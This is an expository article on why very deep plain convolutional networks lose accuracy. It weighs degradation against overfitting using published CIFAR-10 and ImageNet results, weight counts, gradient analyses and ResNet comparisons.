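# Overfitting and accuracy loss in very deep plain convolutional networks

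## Plain convolutional networks, over-parameterisation and how accuracy is measured

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small grids of adjustable numbers, called weights, across the output of the layer before it. Training runs labelled example images through the network and adjusts the weights until its answers match the labels. In a plain convolutional network, each layer feeds only the next. Many later designs include skip connections, which add the output of one layer to the output of another a few layers later.

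When the training images stay the same, adding layers to a plain network first raises its accuracy on new images and then lowers it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) reports results for four plain networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The networks, with 10, 18, 34 and 66 layers, averaged 93.9, 94.8, 93.7 and 91.3 per cent correct on 10,000 images held back from training.

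There are three competing explanations for why very deep plain convolutional networks lose accuracy. The network may train badly. It may fit its training images well but do worse on new ones. Or repeated convolution may remove spatial detail that the network needs to generalise. Telling these apart depends on what the layers compute and, above all, on which errors one measures.

### What the layers compute

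A colour image enters the network as an array of numbers with a height, a width and three channels (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer turns one such array into another, with as many channels as the designer chooses. For each output channel the layer holds a kernel, a small block of weights that covers, say, 3 × 3 positions and every input channel. The layer lays the kernel over each position in turn, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. With x for the input, w for the weights and y for the output:

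y(i, j, o) = max(0, Σ w(h, v, u, o) · x(i + h, j + v, u))

The sum runs over the kernel offsets h and v and the input channels u, while o indexes the output channel. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that a convolution, unlike a general linear map, computes each output from only a few inputs and uses the same weights at every location. The number of weights is therefore kernel height × kernel width × input channels × output channels, regardless of image size.

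The stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. The output is ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1 positions wide, where i is the input width, k the kernel width, p the number of zeros padded on each side and s the stride. With p = 1, a 3 × 3 kernel keeps a 32-pixel width at 32 at stride 1 and halves it to 16 at stride 2.

Pooling is the other common way to shrink an array. It slides a window over each channel separately, keeping the largest value or the average, and has no weights. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found on CIFAR-10 that networks can largely do without it. Their network with stride-2 convolutions had an error rate of 9.08 per cent, against 9.31 per cent for one of the same size that kept max pooling. The four networks above are modelled on that all-convolutional design. They use pooling only at the end, where global average pooling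 reduces each channel to its mean and a last linear layer turns the means into one score per class.

Each number in a deep layer depends on a patch of the original image, called its receptive field. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) shows that this patch widens linearly with the number of convolutional layers, and strides make it widen faster. The receptive field of the last 3 × 3 layer is 27 pixels wide in the 10-layer network and 53 pixels wide in the 18-layer network, which is wider than the 32-pixel image. The extra layers of the 34- and 66-layer networks therefore do not bring more of the image into view.

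Batch normalisation usually sits between the convolution and the ReLU. Training proceeds in batches, small groups of images that each produce one update of the weights. For every channel, batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean μ, divides by the batch's spread and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ · (input − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here σ² is the variance over the batch and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and used it to match the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 7 per cent of the training steps. It is useful in deep networks because it keeps the signal from dying out as it passes through the layers. All four of the plain networks use it. Without it, the 10-layer version reached only 91.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as the 66-layer network with it.

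Depth here means the number of layers with weights, and width means the number of channels per layer. The usual names of the four networks also count the final pooling step as a layer, so the "66-layer" network has 65 layers with weights.

### Two datasets and two errors

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. By convention, 50,000 are used for training and 10,000 for testing. The 2012 version of ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the skip-connected ResNet, uses ImageNet as its main benchmark. Because ImageNet has so many classes, researchers report two error rates. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's best guess is wrong, and top-5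 error is the share for which the right class is not among its five best guesses.

Training error is the share of training images that the trained network misclassifies. Test error is the same share on images it never trained on. What one would really like to know is the chance of a mistake on a fresh image from the same source, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call the true risk; test error is an estimate of it. The difference between test and training error is the generalisation gap. So, trivially,

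test error = training error + generalisation gap.

Most of the dispute over deep plain networks is about which of the two terms on the right goes up.

With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 94 per cent has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. The difference between 93.9 per cent at 10 layers and 93.7 per cent at 34 therefore means very little, but the drop to 91.3 per cent at 66 layers is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images. Accuracy also varies between training runs, because each starts from random weights. When He and colleagues trained one 110-layer ResNet five times, its test error averaged 6.61 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.16.

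A network interpolates when its training error reaches zero. In practice, near-zero error counts, because most training recipes crop and flip the images at random, so the images vary between epochs. The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a network interpolates.

### Counting the weights

A network is over-parameterised when it has enough capacity to fit every training example, and that usually goes with far more weights than examples. The four plain networks make a convenient worked case, since Kornblith and colleagues list every layer. The 10-layer network has:

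- a first 3 × 3 layer from 3 to 96 channels: 3 × 3 × 3 × 96 = 2,592 weights
- two 3 × 3 layers from 96 to 96 channels: 2 × 82,944 = 165,888
- one 3 × 3 layer from 96 to 192 channels: 165,888
- three 3 × 3 layers from 192 to 192 channels: 3 × 331,776 = 995,328
- one 1 × 1 layer from 192 to 192 channels: 36,864
- the final linear layer from 192 channels to 10 classes: 1,920

The sum is 1,368,480, excluding batch normalisation's few thousand scales and shifts. It agrees with the 1.4 million that Springenberg and colleagues give for their template. The deeper networks repeat the same layers two, four and eight times, and each repetition adds 1,612,800 weights.

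| Network | Layers with weights | Weights | Weights per training image | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-layer | 9 | 1.37 million | 27 | 93.9% |
| 18-layer | 17 | 2.98 million | 60 | 94.8% |
| 34-layer | 33 | 6.21 million | 124 | 93.7% |
| 66-layer | 65 | 12.66 million | 253 | 91.3% |

The number of weights alone cannot explain why accuracy eventually falls as the networks get deeper. An old rule of thumb in statistics holds that a model with more parameters than data points will memorise the data and predict badly. By that rule, accuracy should have suffered long before 66 layers, because even the smallest network has 27 weights per training image. Yet increasing this to 60 improved the network.

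The number of weights also does not predict accuracy across designs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks of similar size on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was about 50 per cent for a fully connected network with 1.2 million weights, up to 81 per cent for a small version of the convolutional AlexNet with 1.39 million, and up to 89 per cent for a small Inception network with 1.65 million. All of them fitted at least 99.8 per cent of the training images. The 10-layer plain network has almost exactly as many weights as the small AlexNet but scores 93.9 per cent.

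In their best-known experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels with random ones. The small Inception network still reached 100 per cent training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, no better than guessing. Ordinary image networks can therefore memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels, yet the same networks generalise well on real labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples described by d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, a thirteenth of the number in the 10-layer plain network.

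That proof shows what some setting of the weights could do, not what training finds. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples a network can be trained to fit. They trained a network on a small sample, then retrained it from scratch on larger ones until it no longer reached 100 per cent training accuracy. They also checked that the loss had settled at a true minimum, to rule out runs that had stopped too early. Standard training often fitted far fewer examples than the network had weights. Convolutional networks could fit more correctly labelled images than they had weights, but far fewer randomly labelled ones. Capacity in practice depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the data as well as on size.

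The number of parameters in a model family does not determine its capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), a family with one adjustable number and, by the standard measure, infinite capacity. With sixty weights per image, a plain network can very likely fit its training set, but only the training error shows whether a particular 66-layer network did so.

In many settings, test error rises as a model approaches the interpolation threshold and falls again beyond it, a pattern called double descent. This does not mean that a bigger network is always safe, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. The mathematics is complete for linear and other simple models, but a full account for non-linear deep networks was still missing in November 2026, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

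### Degradation and overfitting

Test error can rise with depth in two ways, and they leave different traces in the training error.

In degradation, adding layers raises the network's error on its training images as well as on test images. Kaiming He and colleagues described this for plain networks in 2015 and wrote that it "is not caused by overfitting".

When a deeper network overfits, its training error stays at or near zero but its test error is higher than a shallower network's. *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler, 2021) reports a clear example in networks with skip connections, all of which reached 100 per cent training accuracy.

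Test accuracy alone cannot show whether a deeper network does worse because it overfits or because it fits its training images poorly. Kornblith and colleagues reported only test accuracy for the four networks, and it fell from 94.8 per cent for the 18-layer plain network to 91.3 per cent for the 66-layer one. If both had fitted their training images perfectly, the generalisation gap would have grown from 5.2 to 8.7 points, which is overfitting. If the 18-layer network had fitted perfectly but the 66-layer one had got 5 per cent of its training images wrong, the deeper network's gap would be only 3.7 points, and the whole loss would come from poor fitting.

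Overfitting is easy to confuse with a failure to fit the training images, and people still do so. *Learning to Play*, a textbook from October 2026, correctly reports that He and colleagues saw training accuracy fall as they added layers, but attributes this to "reasons related to overfitting" (*Learning to Play* (2026)). Overfitting, in the sense used here, rules out a fall in training accuracy. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More images or stronger regularisation (any device that discourages memorising) ought to help a network that overfits, but would do little for one that cannot fit the images it already has.

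Real networks can show both effects, with training error rising slightly while the gap between training and test error widens, and one then has to ask how much each contributes to the loss of accuracy. The two error curves alone can't identify a loss of spatial detail, because a network that has lost the detail might fail to fit its training images, or it might fit them all using the distinctions that remain and then misclassify new ones.

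Testing that idea requires looking inside the network. A layer's representation is the table of its activations (the numbers it outputs) over a set of images, with one row per image and one column per activation. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on that table while the network stays frozen. Its accuracy indicates how much one can tell about the classes from that layer's activations.

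## The view that deep plain networks fail to train

A network that fails to train has high training error. In 2015, He and colleagues trained plain networks of several depths with the same recipe and found that the deeper ones made more mistakes on the training images, an effect called degradation. They concluded that the deeper networks had enough capacity to do better, but that training did not find the right weights.

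### The 2015 experiments

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" compares plain networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. Like the plain VGG networks of 2014, both use mostly 3 × 3 kernels and double the number of channels whenever the height and width of the feature maps halve. Batch normalisation follows every convolution. Each network trained for up to 600,000 updates on batches of 256 images. On the validation images, the 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.94 per cent and the 34-layer network 28.54 per cent.

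A difference of 0.6 points would be weak evidence on its own, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points with 50,000 validation images. The stronger evidence is that the 34-layer network had higher training error throughout the run.

The effect was larger on CIFAR-10, where He and colleagues trained plain networks with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. Training error rose with depth, and the 56-layer network had higher error than the 20-layer one on both training and test images. A 110-layer plain network never got below 60 per cent error, compared with 90 per cent for random guessing. Another group had also seen training error rise with depth on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so He and colleagues thought the problem was fundamental.

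These CIFAR-10 networks are very narrow, with 16 channels in the first third of the layers, 32 in the second and 64 in the last. The 56-layer version has about 0.85 million weights, fewer than the 10-layer network of Kornblith and colleagues, whose much wider 66-layer network still reached 91.3 per cent test accuracy. So the collapse at 110 layers shows that a narrow plain network can fail at that depth, but a wider one may not collapse until it is deeper.

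### The identity construction

Higher training error could mean that the deeper network is unable to represent a good solution. He and colleagues ruled this out with a short argument:

1. Take a trained shallow network with training error e.
2. Make a deeper network by inserting extra layers, each with stride 1 and as many output channels as input channels.
3. Each extra layer is able to compute the identity, meaning that it passes its input on unchanged.
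4. Copy the shallow network's weights into the matching layers and set the extra layers to the identity. The deeper network now gives the same answer as the shallow one for every image, so its training error is also e.
5. The lowest training error within the deeper network's reach is therefore e or less.

The argument depends mainly on its third step, which holds for these networks. If the kernel for output channel o has a 1 at its centre in input channel o and zeros everywhere else, the layer outputs max(0, x), where x is its input. Since x has already passed through a ReLU, it is never negative, so max(0, x) = x. Batch normalisation would rescale the signal, but its learned scale γ and shift β can undo this if γ = √(σ² + ε) and β = μ. The match is only approximate during training, because μ and σ differ a little from batch to batch. It becomes exact at test time, when fixed averages replace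 them.

The construction proves that a good solution exists, so a 34-layer network that fits its training images worse than an 18-layer one does not lack capacity. Training may still fail to find that solution, and He and colleagues read their results as evidence that this often happens, at least in any feasible time.

The construction also guarantees nothing about the test error of a trained deep network. The constructed network has the same test error as the shallow one because they compute the same function, but training may reach different weights that fit the training images equally well and do worse on new ones. The construction is therefore compatible with overfitting, and the only evidence against overfitting is the measured training error.

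### What the 2015 checks ruled out

The obvious explanation was a problem with the gradient. Training lowers the loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the network's scores are. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and each update moves every weight a small step downhill. The learning rate sets the size of the step. To find the slopes for an early layer, the computation works backwards from the output and multiplies by another factor at each layer, so the gradient may shrink exponentially (vanish) or grow exponentially (explode).

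He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause. They checked that the gradients had "healthy norms" (overall lengths) with batch normalisation in place. The 34-layer plain network also still worked, with a top-5 error of 10.02 per cent, against 9.33 per cent for the 16-layer VGG network, which needs about four times as much computation.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports that the degradation remained after training for three times as many updates. The paper conjectures that deep plain networks have "exponentially low convergence rates" and leaves the reason to future work. The longer run does not test that conjecture well, because if training slows exponentially with depth, tripling the number of updates would make little difference.

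### Residual blocks

Their remedy was the residual block. Instead of asking two layers to compute some desired function H(x), the block adds its input to their output:

y = F(x) + x

The two layers now only have to learn the difference F(x) = H(x) − x. If the best thing a block can do is to pass its input on, training can push the weights of F towards zero, which is presumably easier than arriving at an identity kernel through several non-linear layers. The addition costs no extra weights, so He and colleagues could compare networks with the same depth, width and number of weights. Top-1 errors on the ImageNet validation images were:

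| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual | 27.88% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the skip connections sped up early training but hardly changed the final error. At 34 layers, they lowered it by 3.5 points and also lowered the training error. On CIFAR-10, the test error of ResNets fell from 8.75 per cent at 20 layers to an average of 6.61 per cent at 110, although a 1,202-layer ResNet that also fitted its training images had a higher test error than the 110-layer one. The layers inside residual blocks had smaller outputs than those in plain networks, which is consistent with the idea that each block only needs to adjust its input slightly.

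The comparison shows that plain wiring reduces accuracy at 34 layers. It does not identify the cause, because a skip connection both gives gradients a shorter path back and carries early signals forward unaltered.

*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) uses theory to separate what a network can represent from what training finds, for two-layer networks with a single input number. Adding a skip connection to these networks leaves the best functions unchanged, but it makes every point where training could settle with all examples correctly classified a global optimum. He and colleagues had this kind of benefit in mind, although a result for two layers doesn't show how depth affects training.

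### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, looked at how the gradients of different images relate to one another, regardless of the gradients' size. Each update averages the gradients of a whole batch. This average points in a useful direction if similar images have similar gradients, but unrelated gradients mostly cancel out.

The argument runs as follows for a fully connected ReLU network with N neurons per layer and random starting weights of variance 2/N, a standard choice. For any one image, about half the neurons in a layer are active (their output is above zero). Going back through the layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by N × ½ × 2/N = 1, so the gradient keeps its size. For two different images, batch normalisation leaves about a quarter of the neurons active for both. Going back through the layer therefore multiplies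 the covariance of the two gradients by N × ¼ × 2/N = ½. After L layers the correlation between them is

1 / 2^L

which is about 0.001 after ten layers and one in a million after twenty. In a ResNet with batch normalisation the correlation falls only as 1/√L. For a 100-layer ResNet whose residual branches carry a scaling factor of 0.1, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7.

This problem can occur even when every image's gradient has a normal length, because the average over the batch can still be tiny. The average of 128 unrelated gradients of equal length, for example, is only about an eleventh as long as each one.

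Balduzzi and colleagues first demonstrated the effect on a toy network that maps one number to another, plotting its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. In a shallow network, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. In a 24-layer plain network, it looked like white noise, with each value unrelated to its neighbours. A 50-layer ResNet fell in between. They then measured gradients on batches of CIFAR-10 images in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, all with batch normalisation. Without skip connections, the gradients lost their structure much faster with depth, and the average gradient over a batch shrank much faster relative to the spread of gradients in that batch.

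Their most direct test changed the starting weights so that a plain network initially computes a linear function, whose gradients do not shatter. On CIFAR-10, these networks about matched ResNets at depths of up to 198 layers. Ordinary plain ReLU networks got steadily worse with depth and, at 198 layers, fell below the 40 per cent accuracy of a linear baseline. This is good evidence that the starting weights matter a great deal. The evidence for shattering in particular is weaker, because the new starting weights were also orthogonal, which helps deep networks for other reasons, and because they reported only test accuracy for this comparison.

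The theory also describes networks only before training starts. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease as training goes on and called its effect on training an open problem.

### Rough loss surfaces

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, tried to see the difficulty directly. A network's loss depends on hundreds of thousands of weights or more, so it can't be plotted in full. They instead plotted the loss over a plane θ + αδ + βη, where θ is the trained weights and δ and η are random directions. They scaled each filter's part of a direction to match the norm of that filter in the network, because otherwise a network with large weights looks artificially smooth.

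The plain networks were CIFAR-10 ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers whose skip connections were removed. With 20 layers, the plain network's loss surface was a smooth bowl around the solution. With 56 layers it was chaotic, with large regions where the downhill direction does not lead towards the solution, and with 110 layers it was more chaotic still. The ResNets kept a smooth bowl at every depth, and so did wider networks.

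Li and colleagues suggested that this would hurt training because of where it starts. Networks usually start with a loss below about 2.5. In the smooth surfaces the bowl extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so a random start will probably fall inside it. In the deep plain networks the bowl ends at a lower loss, and training may start in the chaotic region, where gradients are not very informative. Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer plain network at all, even with very low learning rates.

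Li and colleagues pointed out that a two-dimensional slice of the loss surface can look smooth even if the surface is rough in other directions. They checked the curvature across the plotted regions and found little hidden roughness in the smooth ones. But each plot is centred on the weights that training found, so the roughness could be partly a result of a bad solution as well as a cause of it.

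The errors they reported for the same networks are at least as informative as the pictures:

| Network | Starting learning rate | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, residual | 0.1 | 0.29% | 7.37% |
| 20 layers, plain | 0.1 | 0.56% | 8.18% |
| 56 layers, residual | 0.1 | 0.05% | 5.89% |
| 56 layers, plain | 0.1 | 6.49% | 13.31% |
| 56 layers, plain | 0.01 | 0.70% | 10.83% |
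| 110 layers, residual | 0.1 | 0.04% | 5.79% |
| 110 layers, plain | 0.01 | 8.73% | 16.44% |

The 110-layer plain network clearly failed to train. Its training error was 8.2 points higher than the 20-layer plain network's, and its test error was 8.3 points higher, so poor fitting of the training data accounts for nearly all of the accuracy loss.

The 56-layer plain network showed strong degradation with a starting learning rate of 0.1, but at 0.01 it fitted all but 0.7 per cent of its training images, nearly as many as the 20-layer network. Its test error was still 2.65 percentage points higher than the 20-layer network's. Higher training error accounts for only 0.14 points of this difference, and the other 2.5 points are a wider generalisation gap.

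This weakens the 2015 case at moderate depth. He and colleagues started training their CIFAR-10 networks at a learning rate of 0.1, so some of the degradation they saw at 56 layers may have come from steps that were too large. Training for longer with the same steps would not have revealed this. The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues give no result for the 20-layer plain network at 0.01, and a smaller learning rate could itself affect generalisation. But it shows that a 56-layer plain network can very nearly fit CIFAR-10 and still lose accuracy on new images.

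### Exploding gradients from batch normalisation

He and colleagues relied on batch normalisation to keep gradients healthy. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, proved that at the start of training it does the opposite. They studied very wide, fully connected plain networks with random weights. In a ReLU network with large batches, the squared norm of the gradient grows by a factor of

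π / (π − 1) ≈ 1.47

for every layer it passes back through. Over 50 layers the squared norm grows about 200 million times, and the norm itself about 14,000 times. Without batch normalisation one can prevent such growth by choosing the right variance for the starting weights. With it, no choice of variance helps, because batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights.

The cause is that batch normalisation makes the output for each image depend on the other images in the batch. If one image changes, the batch's mean and spread change too, and so do the outputs for all the other images. Each layer adds to the difference. Yang and colleagues illustrated this with two batches of 64 points that were identical except for one point. The batches became less alike with each layer until they were barely correlated. Gradients are large when a tiny change in the input makes a large change in the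 output.

In experiments on MNIST, plain ReLU networks deeper than about 50 layers did not train at any batch size, and the limit was nearly the same on CIFAR-10. The limit tracked the predicted rate of gradient explosion.

The conflict with the 2015 check is mostly a matter of timing. Yang and colleagues found that the explosion largely disappears after a single update, because the huge gradients in the early layers make the weights there much larger. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten leaves its normalised output the same but divides its gradient by ten, so larger weights bring the gradients back down. When they trained a 19-layer VGG network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, gradients relative to the size of the weights were about equal in all layers after ten epochs (passes through the training set). He and colleagues gave no figures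 for their norms and did not say when in training they measured them. Yang and colleagues would expect a 34-layer network to have healthy norms a little way into training.

In deeper networks, the first update makes the early layers' weights so large that later gradients hardly change them for the rest of training. Yang and colleagues consider this the main way exploding gradients harm networks of more than 50 layers. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) treats explosion as a more specific form of shattering, so the two accounts need not conflict.

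It is unclear how far this applies to convolutional networks. The theory covers fully connected networks, and the 50-layer limit comes from experiments on them. The 66-layer plain convolutional network of Kornblith and colleagues exceeds that limit and uses batch normalisation, yet it did not collapse.

The explosion also depends on the initial weights. Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, proved that gradients stay bounded at any depth in a batch-normalised network with random orthogonal weights and no ReLUs, if no image in the batch is a linear combination of the others. When they repeated images within a batch, the gradients exploded again. In experiments, they also avoided the explosion in some non-linear networks, but only after reshaping the activation function.

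In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (November 2026), Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues proved a worst-case result for batch-normalised networks. A network's sensitivity to changes in its input, and also to changes in its weights, can grow exponentially with depth, even when no layer's weights amplify anything. The proof for inputs starts from two nearly identical batches, only one of which contains linearly dependent rows, and shows that normalisation drives them apart. The result establishes that this growth can occur for some weights and some batches, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training. Their experiments concern sensitivity to noise in the input rather than the loss of accuracy with depth.

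### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments tested plain networks of only 18 or 19 layers, so they add little evidence about the depths in dispute. Liu and Goh (2025), in *ResNet*, removed the skip connections from an 18-layer ResNet, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 89.9 to 86.0 per cent. The plain version also had a higher training loss and much smaller gradients in its early layers. But they trained for at most 30 epochs. In 2015, plain and residual 18-layer networks reached similar accuracy on ImageNet after a full training run, and the residual one was ahead only early on. The 18-layer plain network of Kornblith and colleagues reached 94.8 per cent. The difference Liu and Goh found may well reflect slow training that was cut short rather than a limit on what the plain network can learn.

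*The Effective Depth Paradox* (Fischer and Pitts, 2026) compared VGG networks with ResNets and GoogLeNet, a network with parallel branches, in five runs each. All the CIFAR-10 accuracies were between 69 and 76 per cent, about 20 points below what such networks usually achieve, so something in the set-up probably held every network back. Accuracy rose from 69.1 per cent for the 11-layer VGG to 71.8 per cent for the 19-layer one, with only 0.3 points coming from the last three layers. Gradients weakened in the deeper VGG networks despite batch normalisation, while those in the ResNets stayed fairly stable. Accuracy levelled off but never fell, so the experiment did not reach the depth where degradation would begin.

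Theorists are still proposing new mechanisms to complement the older explanation based on vanishing gradients. *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) traces the difficulty to the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how a network's outputs change with its weights. In this account, plain networks become harder to optimise with depth because of how the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the Jacobian behave, and skip connections help a randomly initialised network quickly reach a state where training works.

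Vanishing gradients also remain the standard explanation in introductory accounts. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes degradation to vanishing or exploding gradients, although He and colleagues had argued that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause.

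## The view that extra depth overfits

When Li and colleagues trained a 56-layer plain network with small optimization steps, it fitted nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images but did worse on new images than a 20-layer network. According to the overfitting view, this is what usually happens in very deep networks. Most of the evidence for this view comes from ResNets, because they reach near-zero training error at depths where the plain networks of 2015 trained poorly.

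### The 1,202-layer ResNet

The best-known case dates from 2015, when He and colleagues extended their narrow CIFAR-10 ResNet to 1,202 layers, giving it 19.4 million weights against 1.7 million for the 110-layer version. It trained without difficulty and misclassified fewer than 0.1 per cent of its training images, but its test error was 7.93 per cent. Five 110-layer networks averaged 6.61 per cent, and the best of them reached 6.43. Training error was similar at both depths, so almost all of the accuracy loss is a wider generalisation gap. The 1,202-layer network was trained only once, but its test error was 1.3 points above the 110-layer average, about eight times the standard deviation between the 110-layer runs.

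He and colleagues blamed overfitting and suggested that the network might be "unnecessarily large" for such a small dataset. They had deliberately left out strong regularisers such as dropout, which switches off random activations during training, and thought adding them might help.

### Deeper ResNets that all fit their training images

Finding the depth at which accuracy starts to fall requires testing networks of several depths. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Do Deeper Convolutional Networks Perform Better?*, increased the depth of ResNets in small steps up to 50 layers, and their 2021 paper extended the range to 100.

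Each of their ResNets has four stages. The height and width of the arrays halve from one stage to the next while the number of channels doubles, so a network of width w has w, 2w, 4w and 8w channels. Each stage holds a number of two-layer residual blocks, and the depth is

2 + 2 × (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)

where n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of blocks. The 18-layer network has 2, 2, 2 and 2 blocks and the 100-layer network has 3, 4, 39 and 3, so nearly all the extra depth sits in the third stage. At width 64, the networks grow from about 5 million weights at 10 layers to about 60 million at 100, or from roughly 200 to 2,400 per training image.

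Nichani and colleagues trained ResNets on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set (25,000 images), with random crops and flips. They trained each network from three random initializations for 500 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of 10 every 200 epochs. They used squared loss, the average squared difference between the network's scores and the target values for each class, instead of the cross-entropy loss usually used for classifiers.

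At widths 16, 32 and 64, all the networks interpolated, meaning they reached zero training loss, and their test loss fell to a minimum and then rose as depth increased. In the 2020 runs, the curve for width 16 had only levelled off by 50 layers, and its rise appeared in the longer series. Networks of width 8 did not reach zero training loss even at large depths, and their test loss flattened out without clearly rising. Nichani and colleagues attribute this to the networks' failure to interpolate, which fits their claim that depth starts to hurt only in networks that can already fit all the training data.

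They also found that adding blocks in the third stage gave worse results than adding them in the first. They attribute this to a layer adding more effective depth after downsampling. But a third-stage block has four times as many channels as a first-stage block, and therefore sixteen times as many weights, so the comparison changes the number of added weights as well as the position of the blocks.

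These results are for test loss, which can rise while the share of misclassified images stays the same, for instance if the network assigns higher probabilities to its wrong answers.

The training recipe came from *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), which split the error of ResNets into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the average prediction when the same network is trained on many different samples of images, and variance is how much the predictions differ from sample to sample. Deeper ResNets had lower bias and higher variance. Rising variance is an expected sign of overfitting, so this supports the view. But a deeper network can still have lower error if its bias falls by more than its variance rises. With squared loss and 25,000 training images, deeper ResNets, from 18 to 50 layers, did better on CIFAR10-C, a set of corrupted test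 images.

### A plain network that fits and still gets worse

For plain networks, the closest evidence comes from a model that Nichani and colleagues call the Fully-Conv Net. It is a chain of convolutional layers of equal width, each followed by batch normalisation and a leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of a negative input through. A last convolutional layer has one channel per class, and the average of that channel over all positions is the score for the class. The network has no skip connections, downsampling, dropout or fully connected layers. Nichani and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of adding convolutional layers and did not aim for high accuracy.

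They trained these networks to tell apart 2, 5 or 10 classes:

- On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, the two-class task was dogs against cats. The five-class task added birds, deer and horses.
- On ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, there were 1,300 training images per class. The two-class task was kit foxes against English setters, and the larger tasks added more dog breeds and two breeds of cat.

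They shrank the CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 pixels to save computation. Training used cross-entropy loss and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and stopped when training accuracy reached 100 per cent or after 2,000 epochs. They kept the weights with the best training accuracy. They used five random starts for networks of width 16 and three for width 32.

With 2 and 5 classes, training accuracy rose to 100 per cent as layers were added, but test accuracy peaked at a critical depth and then dropped sharply. It kept dropping even in networks well past the interpolation threshold. As depth increased, test accuracy approached that of a fully connected network 4,096 neurons wide, and sometimes fell below it, so the deepest plain networks had lost the advantage that convolution normally gives on images. The critical depth seemed to be larger with more classes.

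In the 10-class runs at width 16, the networks were at or before the interpolation threshold on both datasets. This is not surprising on CIFAR-10, where a 20-layer network of that width has only about 45,000 weights (2,304 per layer) for 50,000 training images. A fall in accuracy at this width could come from the ordinary peak of double descent and have little to do with depth itself. The 10-class runs at width 32 did pass the threshold, and their test accuracy also fell. Those runs and the ones on 2 and 5 classes are the clean evidence of overfitting in a plain network.

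These networks are very different from the plain networks that people normally train. The four networks of Kornblith and colleagues have 96 to 192 channels and shrink the image as it passes through them. Because training could stop as soon as accuracy reached 100 per cent, networks of different depths may also have trained for very different lengths of time. Eight 3 × 3 layers already cover a 16-pixel image, so every later layer only mixes information that is already available. The fall towards the accuracy of a fully connected network could therefore come from a loss of spatial detail just as well as from excess capacity.

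### From zero training error to capacity

Nichani and colleagues reason that, because every ResNet reached zero training error, the worse test loss is "due to the capacity of the deep models, not optimization difficulties". Zero training error does rule out degradation, because there is nothing left to fit. But training could still affect the test loss, because an over-parameterised network can fit the same images in many ways, and training determines which of these fits it reaches.

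A 100-layer ResNet can compute exactly the same function as a trained 18-layer one if its extra layers compute the identity. The extra capacity adds other solutions, some of them worse, but the good solution is still available, so capacity alone does not explain why training arrives at a worse one.

Capacity in general cannot be the explanation, because width adds capacity too. Nichani and colleagues found that test error fell as interpolating ResNets became wider. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a convolutional network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 27.6 per cent near the interpolation threshold to 72.0 per cent at the largest size.

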